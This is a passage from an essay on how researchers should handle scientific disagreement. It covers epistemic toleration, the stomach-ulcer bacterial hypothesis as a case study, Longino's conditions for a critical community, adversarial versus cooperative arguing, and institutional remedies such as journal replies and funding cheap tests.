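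Researchers can't spend years arguing with every opponent, so they need some way to decide which opposing views to keep engaging with.

### Tolerating a view you think is wrong

The debate about meeting in the middle concerns how to treat your own view when a peer rejects it. With Christian Straßer and Jan Willem Wieland, Šešelja asks how to treat your opponent's. They propose epistemic toleration, which means treating a view you think mistaken as a serious rival and staying in critical exchange with the people who hold it. They adapt three conditions from the philosopher Rainer Forst's account of toleration in general:

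- **Objection:** you think the view is wrong in some important way. If you agreed with it or didn't care, you would have nothing to tolerate.
- **Admission:** you have positive reasons to think that its supporters may be reasoning well all the same.
- **Disavowal:** some views are futile, and toleration stops there.

Someone who meets a view that deserves toleration has a duty to read it charitably, as a position a rational person might hold. They also have a duty to treat it as possible competition and keep exchanging criticism with its supporters instead of politely ignoring them. Both duties are meant to improve knowledge, since anyone's view may be biased or wrong and opponents are well placed to notice.

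The admission condition is the hardest to apply. The philosopher Christopher McMahon pointed out that people who know a subject well have usually taken a side already and think their opponents have reasoned badly, while people who don't know it can't judge. Šešelja's answer is to look for indirect signs. One is that the two sides value different things in a theory, such as how much it explains or how well it fits accepted knowledge. Others are how long the dispute has lasted and how many experts are on each side. These signs are typical of disagreements in which both sides reason well, but they don't prove that either side does.

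### Stomach ulcers in 1955 and 1983

Research on stomach ulcers shows what these conditions would have required in practice. Šešelja and Straßer's *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* describes the usual history, in which neither the acid nor the bacterial hypothesis was decisively ahead until 1954. That year, Palmer reported finding no sign of the bacteria in stomach tissue from more than a thousand people.

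A researcher in 1955 who believed that acid causes ulcers would clearly have met the objection condition, because Palmer's large study had just gone against the rival bacterial hypothesis. But she would also have had a reason for admission, since specialists already knew that Palmer's method was unreliable. The hypothesis was not futile, because its supporters could explain away his result and still had ideas for developing it. Toleration would have required somebody to repeat the study with a better stain, even if she still didn't believe the hypothesis.

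Counting experts would have misled her. Radomski and colleagues found that the bacterial view had very few supporters even before Palmer's study, so a count would have made it look hopeless. Yet the main evidence against it was weak. A view that almost everybody ignores may therefore need toleration most. The quality of the evidence against a view and the work needed to check that view are better guides to whether it deserves toleration than the number of its supporters.

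By 1983, when Warren and Marshall sent their abstract to the Australian conference, the acid hypothesis had stronger support. Science-Based Medicine's *H pylori plausibility and Greek tragedy* points out that drugs that neutralized or suppressed acid healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, compared with about 30 per cent for a placebo. But the ulcers often came back when patients stopped taking the drugs, which a lasting infection could explain.

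The organizers therefore had good reasons to doubt the abstract, but not to exclude it, since they had room for most submissions. They may have had a reason other than prejudice for rejecting it, but a tolerant committee could have accepted it and invited an acid specialist to ask the first question. Marshall presented the findings to microbiologists in Brussels later that year, and in 2005 he and Warren won a Nobel Prize. Earlier dissenters had fared worse. People ridiculed the Greek doctor John Lykoudis for treating ulcers with antibiotics.

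The bacterial hypothesis is a favourable example of a neglected view, because it turned out to be right. Nobody knows how many other ideas from the 1950s had equally weak evidence against them but would have wasted researchers' time. That is a reason to begin with short, inexpensive tests of a neglected view rather than a long research programme.

### When does criticism change a community?

A tolerant scientist can still lose to an intolerant conference committee. The philosopher Helen Longino therefore looked for conditions that a whole community should meet. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she gives four:

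- **Venues:** the community has recognized places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and values criticism much as it values original research.
- **Uptake:** people respond to criticism, and over time the community's beliefs change because of it.
- **Public standards:** critics and defenders can appeal to standards they share, and can criticize those too.
- **Tempered equality:** a view's influence depends on the arguments for it and not on its supporters' wealth or power. Longino calls the equality "tempered" because people still differ in knowledge and experience.

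The Australian conference failed to provide a venue for criticism in 1983. Longino's second condition rules out a different failure, in which a community provides venues but ignores what critics say in them. A journal fails this condition if it prints every objection but never asks the original authors to reply, because no one then has a reason to consider the objections.

Uptake is hard to measure, because a community that considers a criticism carefully and rejects it may look the same as one that ignores it. A written reply helps outsiders tell the difference. Shared standards are a problem in the deepest disagreements, because people may disagree about the standards themselves, as Malthus and Ricardo did. The conditions may also conflict with other things scientists want. *Tensions Among Ideals* (Rolin 2021) reports the philosopher Heather Douglas's view that science needs a set of ideals,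 and that a well-functioning community is only one of them.

### Opponent or partner?

Longino's conditions leave open how hard a critic should fight. Stevens and Cohen (2018) distinguish adversarial and cooperative stances in *The Attraction of the Ideal has no Traction on the Real*. An arguer who takes an adversarial stance chooses her moves to win, while one who takes a cooperative stance offers everything she thinks relevant, whichever side it helps.

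Suppose a couple are arguing about who should walk the dog on a cold, wet night, and she remembers that he got up the night before to chase a raccoon away from the rubbish. A perfect cooperator would remind him, even though she would then have to walk the dog.

Bailin and Battersby think that a good arguer always cooperates. Stevens and Cohen think that people should cooperate by default but can have good reasons not to. One reason is bias. People find it easier to think of reasons for their own side, so a group may hear better arguments if each member defends a view. This works only if members admit it when they are beaten. A person's job may also require opposition. If a defence lawyer gives the prosecution a winning argument because she thinks her client is guilty, she fails both him and the court, which relies on her to defend him.

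The remaining reason is that the other person may take advantage. If one person presents only the evidence for his side and the other presents the evidence for both, the first side gets most of the attention. The dog's owner may be wise to keep quiet about the raccoon if her partner regularly uses her fairness to get out of chores. Stevens and Cohen recommend responding with about as much opposition as the other person shows, which is close to Dutilh Novaes's rule of matching the argument to the conflict of interests. But people easily persuade themselves that the other side started it, so this exception is the easiest to abuse.

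A critic can play the opponent without wanting to win. Stevens and Cohen (2020), in *Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality*, compare the ideal critic to a boxer's sparring partner, whose punches feel real but who wants the boxer to improve. They think such critics are rare, because playing an opponent tends to make people want to win.

If one person starts defending a position, the other usually starts attacking it, even if neither intended a contest. A colleague who receives a draft can avoid this by asking whether the author wants her to attack the argument or help repair it, and by asking again with later drafts, since the answer may change.

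### What if the doubt is not sincere?

Charity and toleration both take time, and people can exploit them. Sabien recommends assuming that others are acting in good faith unless there is clear evidence otherwise. He compares this to guessing the colour of marbles drawn from a bag in which 70 per cent are black. Guessing black every time will be right 70 per cent of the time, while guessing black 70 per cent of the time and white the rest will be right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time.

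The comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad. If 70 per cent of critics are sincere, trusting everyone is still the better policy unless being fooled does more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much harm as wrongly dismissing a sincere critic. Being fooled probably isn't that harmful in a conversation between colleagues, but it easily could be when a company is paying for doubt about whether its product kills people.

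With enough money, such a company can also fake the signs Šešelja looks for by prolonging a dispute and hiring experts to take its side, as the tobacco industry did. But it can't easily fake a willingness to accept answers. Longino's demand for uptake applies to dissenters too, so a critic who repeats an objection without addressing the reply has a weaker claim on other people's time. Asking a critic what would change his mind is a quick first test, though a clever one can name evidence that nobody could collect.

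*Applying Epidemiological Reasoning to Epistemic Dissent in Large-Scale Scientific Collaborations*, a conference paper from July 2026, warns that even sincere dissent can become corrosive in large teams whose members depend on one another's work. Such a team might invite objections before it settles its design, then reopen the question only for new evidence. That limits the harm, but a member who notices a flaw late may then struggle to get a hearing.

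### Who benefits from civility?

Hundleby worried that rules of politeness, though they seem an easy way to keep opposition under control, can silence women in particular. One way this happens, according to Stevens and Cohen, is that others mistake a polite woman's claims for suggestions or questions. Her argument may then get less attention than it deserves, even if everyone in the room follows the rules.

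Rules about conduct are fairer if they protect the exchange of reasons without restricting tone. A chair can stop people from interrupting, insulting one another or ignoring a question while still letting them express anger. This won't remove every inequality, because some people start with fewer resources. Stevens and Cohen mention the American judge Richard Posner, who looked up the effects of a drug himself because only one side in a case could afford an expert witness. Some lawyers thought he had overstepped his role, though in some legal systems investigating the facts is part of a judge's job.

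### Should some claims simply lose?

Toleration would be a bad policy if it required researchers to keep debating every claim. They don't need to keep debating whether Euler's formula holds for a picture frame or whether Descartes's total stays constant when bodies collide, because both claims are false. The disavowal condition allows researchers to drop a futile view, but Šešelja gives no precise test for futility, and the geologists who ridiculed continental drift wrongly thought it was futile.

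Researchers can limit the harm of wrongly rejecting a claim by recording why they rejected it. Later readers can then check a counterexample, or repeat a study that used a poor stain. A rejected claim loses its place in textbooks and research budgets, but a new result can bring it back, as happened with vitamin C and cancer. Someone who wants to reopen the question should bring a reason others can check, such as a new result, rather than just keep repeating the claim.

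### What individual arguers can do

A researcher should first find out what kind of disagreement she is in. If her opponent is performing for an audience, she can suggest talking in private or stop arguing. If they disagree about a fact, each can say what would change their mind, and she can go first so that her question sounds less like a trap. If they have different outlooks, she might ask what experiences led to his, expecting to understand him better but not to agree.

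She should also know when to stop talking and read. A reader of Sabien's essay described people who tried to find the crux of a disagreement about surgery although none of them knew any medicine. They would have learned more from a textbook. Arnold's experience suggests that a second conversation a month later may achieve more than continuing the first for another three hours. If the two of them must decide sooner, they can choose a plan they both accept and keep arguing afterwards.

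### What journals, conferences and funders can do

Institutions can't rely on everyone being this patient, especially when researchers are competing for jobs. Šešelja suggests that journal editors invite members of rival camps to comment on each other's papers. Editors could also require a reply and publish it next to the criticism, which would make it easier to see who has answered whom. Conference organizers can make sure that rival camps hear each other, and should not exclude speakers because of the camp they belong to. One competent talk from outside the dominant school will probably teach the audience more than two similar talks from within it.

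An unlikely idea can be worth testing if the benefit of being right is large enough. Suppose a $50,000 test has a 2 per cent chance of confirming a neglected hypothesis, and being right would be worth $10 million to patients. The expected benefit is $200,000, four times the cost. A funding panel would reject this test if it ranked proposals by how likely they are to be right, but it would fund far too many tests if it believed every promise of enormous benefits. One solution is to reserve a small, fixed share of the budget for cheap tests of unpopular ideas, and to require proposers to say in advance which result would make them give up.
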